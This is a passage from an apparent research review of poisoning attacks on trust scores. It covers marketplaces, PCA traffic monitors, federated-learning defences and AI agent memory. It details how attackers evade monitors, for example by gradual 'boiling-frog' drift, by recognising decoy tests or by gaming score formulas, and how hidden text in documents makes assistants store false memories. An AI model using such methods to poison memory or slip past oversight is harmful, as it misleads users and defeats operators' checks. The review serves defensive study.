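None of these attacks required knowledge of the trust rule, so keeping it secret would not have protected any of the five systems. For the last column of the table, each attacker ran several attacks in parallel under separate accounts, leaving out the multiple-listing attack because its success would have dominated the results. The successful accounts earned the money, and the others made few sales.

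The results are better evidence that trust scores can fail than that they resist attack. Kerr and Cohen chose the length of each phase without tuning it, so a different schedule might have made sleepers profitable under the Beta score as well. They report one run for each combination but say that results varied little between runs. Two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, which made reliable sellers harder to find than in most real markets. However, the attacks succeeded even though feedback was honest and complete, which made reliable sellers easier to find.

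### Shifting what counts as normal traffic

A traffic monitor, like the detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, uses past conduct much as a trust score does, although it may not score individual senders. Traffic that it did not flag last week helps define what is normal this week.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested a traffic monitor on recorded traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 hubs. The data gave the traffic volume on each of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. It treated the top four directions as the pattern of normal traffic and raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic fell outside that pattern.

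The simulated attacker controlled one hub and planned to flood a target with traffic. In the week before the flood, it added uneven amounts of junk traffic along the route the flood would take. PCA captures variation, so uneven traffic influences it more than a constant addition would. Suppose a link normally carries about 100 units, and the attacker adds another 100 in every tenth measurement. The average rises by only 10%, but the pattern now includes bursts of 100 units, so a later flood of that size looks much less unusual.

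On clean data, the monitor missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% extra traffic to the poisoned links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The attacker in these tests added the most junk traffic when its hub was already busy. Sending bursts at random times was less effective, so the attacker benefited from knowing how busy its own hub was, but it didn't need to see the rest of the network.

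Poisoning the monitor gradually worked even better. In the boiling-frog attack that Rubinstein and colleagues tested, the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks and then had a 50% chance of evading the monitor. Each week's model had learned from the previous week's junk, so each increase looked small. If the increases compound, the volume after three weeks is about 16% above its original level. Comparing the volume with its level a month earlier would make the monitor more likely to detect the attack, but also more likely to flag honest growth of the same size.

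*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports the same tradeoff between time and volume. Spreading the poisoning over several weeks greatly reduced the junk traffic the attacker needed and lengthened the attack only moderately. For an attacker worried about being noticed while preparing, a delay of a few weeks is a minor drawback.

Using more than four directions to describe normal traffic did not protect the monitor. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) instead replaced PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme measurements. Poisoning brought the original monitor close to random guessing, while the replacement resisted it much better and raised far fewer false alarms under attack. The replacement needed no record of who sent which traffic. But a robust method can only discount data that looks extreme compared with the rest, and the bounds on how far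 an attacker can shift an average suggest that it would fail if the attacker supplied enough of the traffic.

In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, first presented in 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) used gradual change against defences that filter out extreme reports. They attacked network coordinate systems, which give every computer a position on an imaginary map. The distance between two computers on the map predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. The file-sharing program Vuze used such a system. Computers work out their positions partly from what others report, so a malicious one can distort the map by lying.

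Earlier defences rejected reports that differed too much from the rest. In a frog-boiling attack, malicious computers send false reports with errors small enough to pass the filter and all in the same direction, so the filter ends up comparing new reports with a distorted map. Chan-Tin and colleagues found that this caused more disruption than the cruder attacks the filters were designed to stop, and concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure these systems. *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks* (Seibert, Nita-Rotaru and State, 2012) notes that peer-to-peer calls and video streams rely on such maps, and that attackers can use the maps to disrupt or eavesdrop on the traffic.

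Kerr and Cohen's marketplace simulations assumed that buyers eventually learned the truth about every sale. In these experiments, a traffic monitor or coordinate system receives no confirmation of whether an ordinary report was accurate.

### Preparing a model to fail in one step

Gradual attacks usually do some visible damage along the way, so an operator who tracks a model's accuracy might notice it fall and stop training. Pang, Yang and colleagues designed an attack that postpones almost all of the damage, aimed at models that keep learning from new data as it arrives (*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, 2021).

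Their experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Karimireddy and colleagues also used. The model trained on clean data for 40 passes through the collection, or 20,000 steps. The attacker then altered the training for two more passes, or 1,000 steps, while keeping accuracy almost unchanged. When the model then received a single batch of ordinary images, called the trigger, its accuracy fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in one step. Without those 1,000 steps of preparation, one poisoned batch lowered the clean-trained model's accuracy only from 83.38% to 72.07%.

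A learning step normally improves the model on the current batch and, because images have much in common, on other images too. During the preparation, the attacker chooses changes that keep the model's accuracy close to what clean data would give, while moving its parameters to a point where an ordinary learning step on the trigger batch will improve it on that batch but make it worse on everything else.

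The damage was much smaller in Pang and colleagues' tests of online learning, where the attacker could make only slight changes to each image, of at most 16 on a scale of 255. With the most effective combination of techniques, one step lowered accuracy from 80.17% to 69.08%. A poisoned trigger without preparation lowered it only from 83.38% to 80.85%. Preparation therefore multiplied the harm in both settings, but the drop to 27.66% doesn't show what an attacker with limited control over the data can do.

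The attack also requires far more knowledge than the marketplace frauds do. The attacker knows the model's parameters at every step and the trigger batch in advance. In the version for federated learning, the attacker also knows the random choices that determine which clients take part. By default, the attacker alters all the data during the preparation. This is 4.76% of the data over the whole run, but a server with a trust score would receive no honest contributions for 1,000 consecutive steps. An attacker who controlled one client in ten might achieve much less.

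The most troubling detail for trust scores is that the trigger can be a clean contribution. A system that judges contributors by whether accuracy fell after their latest contribution would approve the attacker throughout the preparation and then penalise whoever sent the trigger, possibly an honest client. Restoring a recent copy of the model might not help, since a copy saved during the preparation could have the same weakness. The operator would need a copy from before the preparation began, and could learn little from the accuracy record about when that was.

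## Simulations of federated learning

A federated server never sees its clients' data, so it can judge an update only by comparing it with a reference. The reference can be the last combined update, the client's past updates, other clients' updates, or an update the server computes from its own small dataset. In simulations, each kind of comparison stops some standard attacks, but an attacker who knows the reference can often send harmful updates that stay close to it.

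### What momentum and clipping gain

Momentum, each client's running average of its gradients, gives the server the kind of memory that Karimireddy and colleagues proved it needs. Their centered clipping uses memory a second time. If a client's momentum lies more than a fixed radius from the last aggregate, the combined update from the previous round, the server shortens the difference to that radius before averaging:

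clipped update = last aggregate + (update − last aggregate) × min(1, radius/distance)

The simulations included an attack called "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE), which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published in 2019. The attackers calculate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for every parameter, then all send the mean shifted by a fraction of the standard deviation. With 25 clients and five attackers, ALIE's formula sets the shift at about a quarter of a standard deviation, and many honest updates lie further from the mean than that.

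*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) reports accuracies from a similar experiment. Twenty-five clients shared the CIFAR-10 photographs evenly, and five of them attacked throughout the roughly 6,250 rounds of training. With a clipping radius of 1, the ALIE attack left the model at 36.89% accuracy without momentum, 80.09% with a momentum of 0.9 and 84.59% with 0.99. Most of that gain comes from momentum itself, since the trimmed mean, which uses no reference from earlier rounds, also improved, from 49.64% to 82.90%.

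The attack depends on shifting the model in nearly the same direction every round. Özfatura and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between shifts in successive rounds, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and found an average of at least 0.94. When they reversed the shift every other round, training with the trimmed mean converged normally, because each shift undid the one before.

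### Attacking from the server's own reference point

The server broadcasts a new model each round, so any client can compute the last combined update by dividing the difference between the two latest models by the learning rate. Özfatura and colleagues used this to build an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP).

Suppose the clipping radius is 1 and the honest clients' current average lies 3 units from the last aggregate. An older attack starts from that average and adds a harmful push of 1 unit, at right angles to the line from the last aggregate to the average. The result is 3.16 units from the last aggregate, so the server shrinks the difference to 1. This leaves only 0.32 units of the push and 0.95 units in the honest direction. ROP adds the same push to the last aggregate instead. Its update is 1 unit away, so the server leaves it intact but clips the honest updates.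 The poisoned result then becomes the reference for the next round.

Clipping also leaves any update within the radius unchanged, whether or not it follows the direction of the last aggregate. ROP pushes at right angles to a point at or near the last aggregate. Momentum makes the aggregate change slowly. This steadiness exposes older attacks, but it also keeps ROP's push in roughly the same direction, so the push accumulates.

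The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the data shared evenly among 25 clients, five of them attackers. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Combining rule | ALIE, no momentum | ALIE, momentum 0.99 | ROP, no momentum | ROP, momentum 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, radius 1 | 36.89% | 84.59% | 22.79% | 48.91% |
| Geometric median | 31.90% | 72.26% | 37.80% | 52.60% |
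| Trimmed mean | 49.64% | 82.90% | 60.70% | 65.90% |

With momentum, centered clipping is the best of these rules against ALIE but the worst against ROP. Momentum still helps against ROP, but the clipped model is about 35 percentage points less accurate than under ALIE.

The abstract gives the damage as "up to %33" in the best case, which seems to mean a fall in accuracy. The falls reported in the results are somewhat larger, at nearly 35 points on CIFAR-10 and 40 on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. One CIFAR-100 test, with a radius of 0.1, ended at 33.36% accuracy, but that isn't the lowest figure in those tests.

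Accuracy depends heavily on the number of attackers and on how the data is spread across clients. These accuracies are for centered clipping with a radius of 1 and a momentum of 0.99. In the last column, each client has a different mix of image classes.

| Attackers among 25 clients | ALIE, even data | ROP, even data | ROP, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.74% | 85.10% | 75.24% |
| 2 | 86.75% | 79.55% | 51.07% |
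| 3 | 85.86% | 65.88% | 36.95% |
| 5 | 84.59% | 48.91% | 26.36% |
| 7 | 79.97% | 45.82% | 22.61% |

Among 25 clients, one attacker does little harm if the data is distributed evenly across clients, but two are enough to ruin a model trained on unevenly distributed data. Two attackers are 8% of the clients, and operators of real systems can rarely guarantee that the malicious share is smaller than that.

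In these tests the attackers also knew the honest clients' current updates, which real attackers seldom do. But a version of ROP that uses only the last aggregate, which the server sends to every participant, also works. It brought centered clipping down to 40.08% with a momentum of 0.9 and to 57.02% with 0.99.

ROP's updates also looked more normal than the honest ones. With a radius of 1 and a momentum of 0.9, the attackers' updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 to the last aggregate, compared with 0.07 for honest updates. A trust score that rewarded agreement with the last aggregate would have ranked the attackers above the honest clients.

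### Hiding the reference

Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centered clipping, a fix that makes the reference hard to predict. The server ranks clients by their similarity to the last aggregate and splits the ranking into three groups. It then forms small buckets by drawing one client at random from each group. It averages and clips each bucket in turn, using the result as the reference for the next.

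ROP attackers all send updates that resemble the last aggregate, so they tend to land in the same group and therefore in different buckets. The server averages each attacker's update with those of two other clients before clipping, and after the first bucket the reference is no longer the point the attackers aimed at. ALIE attackers send updates that resemble the honest average, so they can spread across groups and end up in the same bucket.

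With a momentum of 0.9, the repaired rule came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Full recovery for every momentum setting required a second round of clipping, and the other attacks then did about as much damage as they do against ordinary centered clipping. These results are more qualified than the paper's conclusion, which claims complete robustness against ROP. The tests also used existing attacks, so they don't show how well the repaired rule would resist an attacker who accounts for the random buckets when designing updates.

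None of these attackers had an honest phase, and none needed one, because these rules give every client the same weight.

### Testing clients with decoys

RECESS, by Yan and colleagues, gives clients a score that they can raise or lower, and it doesn't compare clients with one another. In a test round, the server takes a client's last update, shortens it, rotates it by about 18 degrees and returns it as if it were the new aggregate. The client trains as usual and responds.

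Yan and colleagues expect an honest client to keep moving towards whatever suits its own data, so that its response roughly agrees with the decoy. They expect an attacker, who recalculates the most damaging update each round, to react erratically. If s is the cosine similarity between decoy and response, and L is the length of the response, the score changes by

0.1 × s/L if s is positive, or 0.1 × s × L if s is negative

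Every client starts with a score of 1. Deductions take effect immediately, but a client starts earning credit only after about ten good rounds. The server excludes a client whose score reaches zero, and it weights the others by e raised to the power of their score.

Those weights vary fairly little with the score. A client with a score of 1 counts only 2.7 times as much as one just above zero. If a fifth of the clients are attackers and their scores have fallen to 0.1, they still hold about 9% of the total weight. Most of the protection therefore comes from excluding clients, which takes about ten failed tests at a typical deduction of 0.1.

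In the main experiments, 20% of clients were attackers who poisoned continuously. The CIFAR-10 test used 50 clients over 1,200 rounds, the handwritten digits test used 100 clients over 500 rounds, and the test on the Purchase dataset used 80 clients over 1,000 rounds. A fourth test drew 60 clients at a time from the 3,400 in FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and ran for 1,500 rounds.

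The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers could see the honest updates. FLTrust scores each update by comparing it with one that the server computes from its own clean data. Min-Max makes a malicious update as harmful as possible while keeping it no further from any other update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The tailored attack is similar but also uses knowledge of the server's rule for combining updates.

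| Attack | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | RECESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.05% | 63.41% | 65.54% |
| ALIE | 64.36% | 61.89% | 60.85% |
| Min-Max | 37.09% | 52.29% | 62.02% |
| Tailored to the rule | 22.76% | 46.36% | 60.43% |

RECESS is clearly the strongest defence against the last two attacks. Against ALIE, it does worse than the trimmed mean, which keeps no scores. This is probably because RECESS is designed to detect erratic behaviour, and the shift in ALIE hardly changes direction from one round to the next. ALIE was also a weak attack in this setting. Each client computed its gradient from 250 images, compared with 32 in the centered clipping experiments, and a larger batch leaves less noise to mask the attack.

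### Poisoned data passes the test

All of those attacks manipulate the update directly. An attacker can also feed false data to unmodified training software. The decoy test then has little to detect, because a client with wrong labels still trains consistently towards its own data, as an honest client does.

Yan and colleagues tested label flipping, in which attackers swap the labels on their training images. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy to 41.45% with plain averaging and 44.15% with RECESS, while FLTrust kept it at 57.48%. They also tested a backdoor attack, in which malicious clients enlarge their updates so that the hidden behaviour survives averaging. The backdoor worked every time against RECESS on both datasets tested, while overall accuracy stayed near normal. Against FLTrust, it worked 2.48% of the time on CIFAR-10 and never on handwritten digits.

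A variant of RECESS that replaces the weighted average with the median stopped the backdoor completely and kept accuracy at 61.48% under label flipping. The median probably accounts for most of this protection, because the trust scores had barely helped on their own. Yan and colleagues present the result as evidence of RECESS's versatility.

### When the attacker recognises the decoy

A decoy is a slightly altered copy of the client's own last update, which gives it away. An attacker who also controls some clients that train normally can use them to estimate the true aggregate. If the message from the server looks more like the attacker's last update than like this estimate, it is probably a test, and the attacker can behave honestly until it is over. (The inequality printed in the paper has the attacker poison in exactly that case, which is presumably a misprint.)

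Yan and colleagues ran this adaptive attack on FEMNIST with varying numbers of tests. Accuracy without an attack was about 82%.

| Tests during training | Continuous poisoning | Poisoning that pauses for tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.82% | 24.82% |
| 10 | 79.83% | 34.56% |
| 50 | 80.48% | 68.47% |
| 100 | 81.06% | 78.15% |
| 200 | 81.14% | 80.11% |

They conclude that the adaptive attack has little impact on the final model, which is fair for 100 tests or more. But with ten tests, the number they recommend as sufficient for most cases, the attack cut the model's accuracy by more than half. More tests solve the problem, but the server makes no progress on the shared model during a test round, so 200 tests would use up 13% of a 1,500-round run.

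The attackers had more trouble when they couldn't see the honest updates. In that case, accuracy was 64.81% with ten tests and 78.47% with 50.

A larger change in direction makes a decoy harder to recognise, because it resembles the client's last update less, but it also makes the response less accurate at separating attackers from honest clients. The server's 18-degree change is a compromise between these two effects.

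### The sleeper that nobody simulated

The adaptive attacker watches for tests, whereas a sleeper would build up its score before attacking. Yan and colleagues reject the sleeper attack as a threat without testing it in an experiment. They give three reasons: later honest training repairs occasional poisoning, real clients often take part only once and have no rounds to spare for good behaviour, and a temporary lapse in detection isn't a serious security concern.

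Another of their experiments gives the first reason some support. The server combined only ten randomly chosen updates per round, so attackers couldn't poison continuously. Accuracy under the Min-Max attack with the trimmed mean was 55.48%, compared with 37.09% when every client took part in every round. But honest training can repair a model only if enough of it follows the attack, so a sleeper can prevent the repair by waiting until the last few rounds to attack.

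The second reason undermines RECESS as much as it does the sleeper. If clients usually take part once, the server can't test any of them ten times, and their scores never move far from the starting value. When hospitals or banks train together for months, clients do return, but a malicious client then has time to earn trust by behaving well.

The formula for the score also lets an attacker gain trust unusually quickly during an honest phase. Credit is proportional to s/L, the response's similarity divided by its length, so a short response earns more than a long one with the same similarity. Yan and colleagues chose this to discourage large updates from dominating the average. Suppose a typical honest response has a similarity of 0.5 and a length of 1, which earns 0.05 once credit begins. An attacker who sends the decoy back at a tenth of that length has a similarity of 1 and earns 1, without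 training on any data.

After two such credits, the attacker's score is 3 and an honest client's is 1.1. If a fifth of the clients do this, they hold about 63% of the total weight. Each failed test deducts 0.1, so it takes 30 failures to exclude an attacker. These numbers follow from the published formula, which has no upper limit on the score. A limit of 1 would remove the advantage, but good conduct could then only repair a damaged score.

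Neither Yan and colleagues nor Özfatura and colleagues varied the length of an honest phase or simulated an attacker that planned its behavior around its own score. Their results therefore describe attackers that start harming the model at once or pause only when they suspect a test. The results do not show whether an attacker could do more harm after 100 honest rounds than after ten.

### Comparing each client with its own past

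Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, score clients from their ordinary updates, so the server needs no test rounds. KeTS compares each update with the same client's previous one. Everyone starts with a trust score of 1, and the server subtracts a multiple of this penalty:

penalty = (1 − s) + distance between the two updates

Here s is again the cosine similarity. If it is negative, so the client has turned by more than 90 degrees, the score drops straight to zero. The server then looks for a natural gap in the distribution of scores and separates the clients on either side of it. Clients with higher scores are also more likely to be selected in later rounds.

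An honest phase works against a sleeper that switches abruptly to poisoning. Its next update is judged against its earlier honest ones, so a sudden reversal brings its trust to zero in a single round, however long it has behaved well. An attacker who poisons from the first round has no honest record to contradict. Because the penalty is never negative, good conduct can only slow the loss of trust, and a sleeper can't save up credit as it could under RECESS.

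An attacker can avoid triggering the rule for reversals by turning gradually, which is another form of frog-boiling, with the attacker's own past updates as the slowly moving standard. Suppose all updates have a length of 1, and an attacker turns by 10 degrees each round. Successive updates then have a similarity of 0.985 and a distance of 0.17, for a penalty of 0.19 per round. After 18 rounds, the attacker is pushing in the opposite direction. An honest client with noisy updates, whose successive similarity averages 0.5, has a penalty of 1.5 per round. The score would therefore penalize the honest client about eight times as heavily as the attacker.

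Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in KeTS, because an attacker who always sends the reverse of an honest update is as consistent as an honest client. They propose an extension for such attacks and for targeted ones such as label flipping.

The main comparison of KeTS with other defences covers six attacks, all by attackers who can see the honest updates, on three image datasets and one set of network-traffic records. KeTS beat the best competing defence by an average of more than 24% on handwritten digits, 14% on clothing images, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on the traffic records. All six attacks, including Min-Max, solve an optimisation problem in each round, which suits a defence that looks for inconsistency. The comparison leaves out the attacks ALIE and ROP, whose pushes stay steady, and the defence RECESS, because its code wasn't available.

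### Combining several signals

Younesi and colleagues built FLARE on the idea that a client may find it harder to game three measures at once than one. FLARE combines how consistently a client performs, how unusual its updates look, and how its behaviour changes over time. It adjusts the weight of each measure according to the progress of training and the attacks that the server has recently detected.

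FLARE also changes its threshold for trusting a client, which is lenient in early rounds, when the model benefits from varied contributions, and stricter later. The stricter checks should limit the harm a sleeper does if they catch its first bad updates, but the early leniency makes those rounds the easiest time to build a reputation. FLARE also lets clients with poor scores recover, which honest clients with a bad connection need but on-off attackers can exploit.

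Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 clients, 5% to 30% of them malicious, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. The attacks included ALIE, label flipping and their own low-rate injection, which they call Statistical Mimicry. They report that FLARE improved robustness by 16% at best over other methods and kept convergence within 30% of training without attacks, which could still be a considerable loss.

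Statistical Mimicry is a useful benchmark because it is designed to work gradually, but the team that designed it also designed FLARE, the defence it tests. Centered clipping looked nearly unbeatable until another group built an attack around its reference point, and an attacker could try to imitate several of the quantities used in FLARE's score.

FLARE's clients also add random noise to their updates to protect their privacy, and the server scores only the noisy versions. Younesi and colleagues recognise that stronger privacy makes attacks harder to detect. ALIE's shift is a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, so if noise doubles the spread of the updates, attackers can shift their updates twice as far without looking more unusual.

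### Scoring each round afresh

FLTrust (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2021) keeps no record of clients' past behavior. In each round, the server computes an update from its own small, clean dataset and rescales every client's update to the same length. A client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, or zero if that similarity is negative. The server weights each client's update by this score.

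Younesi and colleagues argue that defences which judge each round separately are vulnerable to attackers who behave well for several rounds first. This is doubtful for FLTrust, which would give a harmful update the same trust after a thousand honest rounds as in round 1. Its real weakness is that a bad round doesn't lower a client's trust in later rounds. An attacker who finds an update with positive trust can send a similar one every round, and the server never combines the evidence from different rounds.

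In principle, it isn't difficult to find a harmful update that FLTrust still trusts. An update at an angle θ to the server's gets a trust score of cos θ and pushes the model sideways by sin θ. The push that gets through is the product of the two, which is greatest at 45 degrees, where the trust score is 0.71 and the product is half of the largest possible sideways push. At 80 degrees the score is only 0.17 but still positive. FLTrust therefore limits how much a malicious client can do in each round, but the client can continue indefinitely.

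In the tests by Yan and colleagues, FLTrust did better than RECESS against label flipping and the backdoor because attackers couldn't influence its reference, an update computed from clean data. A poisoned client's updates can be perfectly consistent with its past ones, but they will tend to differ from this reference. However, the server needs clean data to compute the reference, and privacy rules may prevent it from collecting any.

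### Why honest clients with unusual data lose trust

A phone whose owner writes in a rare dialect sends updates that differ from most others, because the model makes different mistakes on that owner's text. A server cannot distinguish these updates from an attack by comparing clients with one another.

A defense can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In tests by Yan and colleagues on FEMNIST, where each client has different writers' characters, plain averaging reached 82.35% accuracy. Krum, which picks the update closest to most of the others, reached only 68.63%. RECESS reached 82.30% because it checks whether a client responds consistently to a decoy, regardless of whether the response resembles other clients' responses.

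RECESS can still wrongly penalise honest clients. When Yan and colleagues raised the deduction from 0.1 to 0.2, the server detected attackers sooner, but honest clients' scores became easier to damage by mistake, as expected from the break-even rate for rewards and penalties.

Centered clipping, which compares each update with the last aggregate, also affects clients with unusual data. Their updates lie far from the aggregate in every round, so the method keeps shortening them. Özfatura and colleagues found that with uneven data, a momentum of 0.99 and a clipping radius of 0.1, training failed even when all clients were honest. Karimireddy and colleagues had found the method stable across a wide range of radii, but in tests without momentum.

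A server's own dataset helps only if it represents all clients' data. Gangwal and colleagues point out that when clients' data varies widely, FLTrust's clean sample may differ so much from some clients' data that their honest updates look like outliers. Under the cosine rule, an honest client whose update is at 80 degrees to the server's would have a trust score of 0.17, less than a quarter of the score for the attacker at 45 degrees.

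Trust scores based on a client's history aren't automatically safer. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and assigns less trust to clients whose updates differ from the prediction. Yan and colleagues compared it with RECESS on CIFAR-10, under an attack that optimises its update each round. When the data was shared evenly among clients, the trained model reached 63.84% accuracy with FLDetector and 63.90% with RECESS. When each client's data came mostly from a few classes, accuracy fell to 35.44% with FLDetector but only to 60.18% with RECESS.

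## Tests on the memory of AI agents

A false note in an AI agent's memory stays there until someone deletes or replaces it, and it can mislead the agent in every later session on the same subject. In federated learning, by contrast, honest updates in later rounds can repair some of the damage after the server accepts a poisoned update.

### How one false memory reaches many sessions

An agent with long-term memory writes notes during a session, retrieves the notes that best match a later request, and uses them to answer or act. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) contrasts this with an assistant that has no memory, where an attack ends with the request that carried it. Once a false note is in an agent's memory, it can affect later answers without further action by the attacker. If the agent answers ten questions a week on the note's subject, one note can spoil 520 answers in a year.

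*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured each step of such an attack. The attacker controls only something the user asks the assistant to read, such as a document or web page. Text hidden there leads the assistant to store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The attacker can't see the memory and takes no part in later conversations.

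The first test used 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, storing only 15 of the 200 that were meant to change the assistant's actions. Pulipaka and colleagues then placed false memories in new conversations, without the original document. According to the abstract, once the assistant had retrieved these memories, they led to the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases. The introduction gives the same range as the retrieval rate, so it is unclear which the figure measures. The attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the tests of conversational behaviour when all three steps were combined and a separate program managed the memory.

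Pulipaka and colleagues call this "sleeper" poisoning because the memory lies dormant. The attacker does no honest work beforehand to build up a trust score. The user's assistant writes the false note itself, so a system that scores writers would attribute the note to the assistant, which may have a spotless record.

An agent can assign trust to the writer of a note in its memory, to the note's content, or to the channel the information came through. A writer earns trust over time. A content score comes from judging the note, usually when the agent stores it. Channel trust is typically a fixed label that the designer gives each channel, such as the user's messages, a tool's output or a web page.

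### Trust in the writer

Bhardwaj tested a sleeper agent that performed 100 normal operations and then wrote content that contradicted existing memories. Its trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the blocking threshold of 0.3. An agent that wrote false content from the start ended at 0.048. Honest agents ended at about 0.945, and the system blocked none of them.

These scores show that the sleeper eventually falls below the 0.3 threshold, and we can use them to estimate how many false writes the store accepted first. Under the Beta(2,1) rule that Bhardwaj used in the tests, a score of 0.902 after 100 normal operations means that each operation added about 0.07 to the count of good acts. Each false write must then have added about 0.27 to the count of bad acts to bring the score down to 0.249 after 100 of them. At these rates, the score drops below 0.3 at about the 77th false write.

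Bhardwaj's second scoring rule, which starts every agent at 1.0 and adds or subtracts small amounts, would block the same sleeper at the 84th false write if the score can't rise above 1. The two rules agree less well for other lengths of honest phase:

| Honest writes before the attack | False writes before a block, Beta rule | False writes before a block, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 42 |
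| 100 | 77 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 642 | 461 |

All these figures are estimates that assume the system detects every false write. A longer honest phase helps the attacker under both rules, because neither has a forgetting factor.

Detection is harder than the test suggests. A false statement about a subject the memory doesn't yet cover contradicts nothing, so it may not lower the writer's trust score. An attacker can also mix true and false writes to stay below the break-even rate. With the increments estimated above, an agent could have more than a third of its writes flagged and still keep its trust score above 0.3 indefinitely. None of Bhardwaj's three scenarios includes such an attacker.

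Blocking an agent does not remove the notes it has already written. The system records who wrote each note, so an operator can find all of the sleeper's notes, but must then separate the honest ones from the false ones. Each note also keeps the trust score its writer had when writing it, so the sleeper's first false notes carry the highest score it ever earned.

### Trust in the content

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* concerns an agent that answers questions about hospital records and whose memory all staff share. An ordinary user tries to plant notes that make the agent look up the wrong patient. To defend against this, a language model and a set of fixed checks give each candidate note an initial trust score between 0 and 1, and the system stores only notes with high scores. The score then decays with age because old information is more likely to be obsolete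 or corrupted, so a poisoned memory should gradually recover.

Age decay is the reverse of slowly earned trust, because a note is most trusted when it has just arrived. Suppose trust halves every 90 days and the agent retrieves only notes that score above 0.5. If a nurse records a patient's penicillin allergy in January, the agent no longer retrieves the note by mid-April. A false note about the allergy written that week starts with full trust, and the agent does not retrieve the nurse's note to contradict it. Age decay does protect against a planted memory that lies dormant for more than 90 days. But it favours whoever writes most often, and an attacker with a script can repeat a false note more easily than a nurse can keep re-entering an allergy.

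The attack experiments in the same paper suggest that old, correct notes are a good defence. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine notes in memory, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to about 7% and 0%. The agent retrieved only three notes at a time, and these tended to be genuine ones. When it retrieved ten, the success rates rose to 38% and 27%. If the genuine notes expire, the agent loses this protection. The percentages are rough because the tests involved a single pair of patients.

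*Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which notes to keep on small devices with little storage. Two rules that favour recent or recently used notes left an attack's success rate at 0.75, the same as deleting nothing. A rule that also penalised notes of doubtful origin cut the rate to zero, and removing that penalty returned it to 0.75. In these tests, a note's age was a poor guide to whether it was poisoned.

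The hospital defence depends mainly on its first judgement of each note, which failed in opposite ways with two models. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidate notes, including the harmless ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash stored 82 of 151 candidates, including 54 poisoned ones. All 82 had the maximum score of 1.0, so a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of the poisoned notes. Neither run shows whether age decay helps, because GPT-4o-mini stored nothing and the notes Gemini stored all still had full trust when retrieval was tested.

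### Why confident text earns trust

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) shows how an attacker can raise a content score through wording alone. Singh's memory system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as which database a project uses. A language model estimates how reliable each new statement is from its phrasing. "Confirmed" and "definitely" raise the estimate, while "maybe" and "I think" lower it.

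This works well when confident speakers tend to be right. In 48 artificial scenarios of that kind, where people contradicted one another, Nous gave the correct current answer every time. Always believing the latest statement gave the correct answer in 67% of cases. Nous was wrong in all 12 further scenarios where the true statement was hesitant and the false one confident. False statements in a confident style received an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant ones. This shows that whoever writes the text controls the score, but it isn't evidence that an attacker could beat a particular product, because Singh wrote both the false statements and the scorer.

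The remedy is to cap the score by provenance, the record of where the information came from:

reliability = the smaller of (trust in the channel, trust in the content)

Confident wording then can't raise a statement above the level set for its channel. Singh tested the cap in simulations where four trusted statements had established a fact and an attacker then contradicted it through a channel with a trust of 0.2. The table gives the attacker's success rate:

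| How the memory decides | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest statement wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust in content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust capped by provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even 50 false statements fail because of how reliability affects the odds. With two possible answers, a statement of reliability r multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by r/(1 − r). At 0.2 the multiplier is 0.25, so every false statement makes the false answer less likely. At 0.5 the multiplier is 1 and the statement has no effect. At 0.6 it is 1.5, so each false statement makes the false answer more likely. If each of the four trusted statements has a reliability of 0.9, together they create odds of 6,561 to 1, which 22 false statements at 0.6 overturn. Singh reports that in the simulations the defence likewise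 holds up to a channel trust of 0.5, however many false statements there are, and fails above about 0.55.

Under the published formula, the limit is one divided by the number of possible answers. With five answers it is 0.2. With six it falls to about 0.17, so a flood of statements with a trust score of 0.2 would succeed. A statement with a score below the limit counts as evidence against its own claim, so repeating the truth through a distrusted channel would lower the memory's confidence in it. A designer could prevent this by never letting a multiplier fall below 1.

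The cap also weakens true corrections, because it can't separate them from false ones that arrive by the same route. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest scenarios.

### What a channel label is worth

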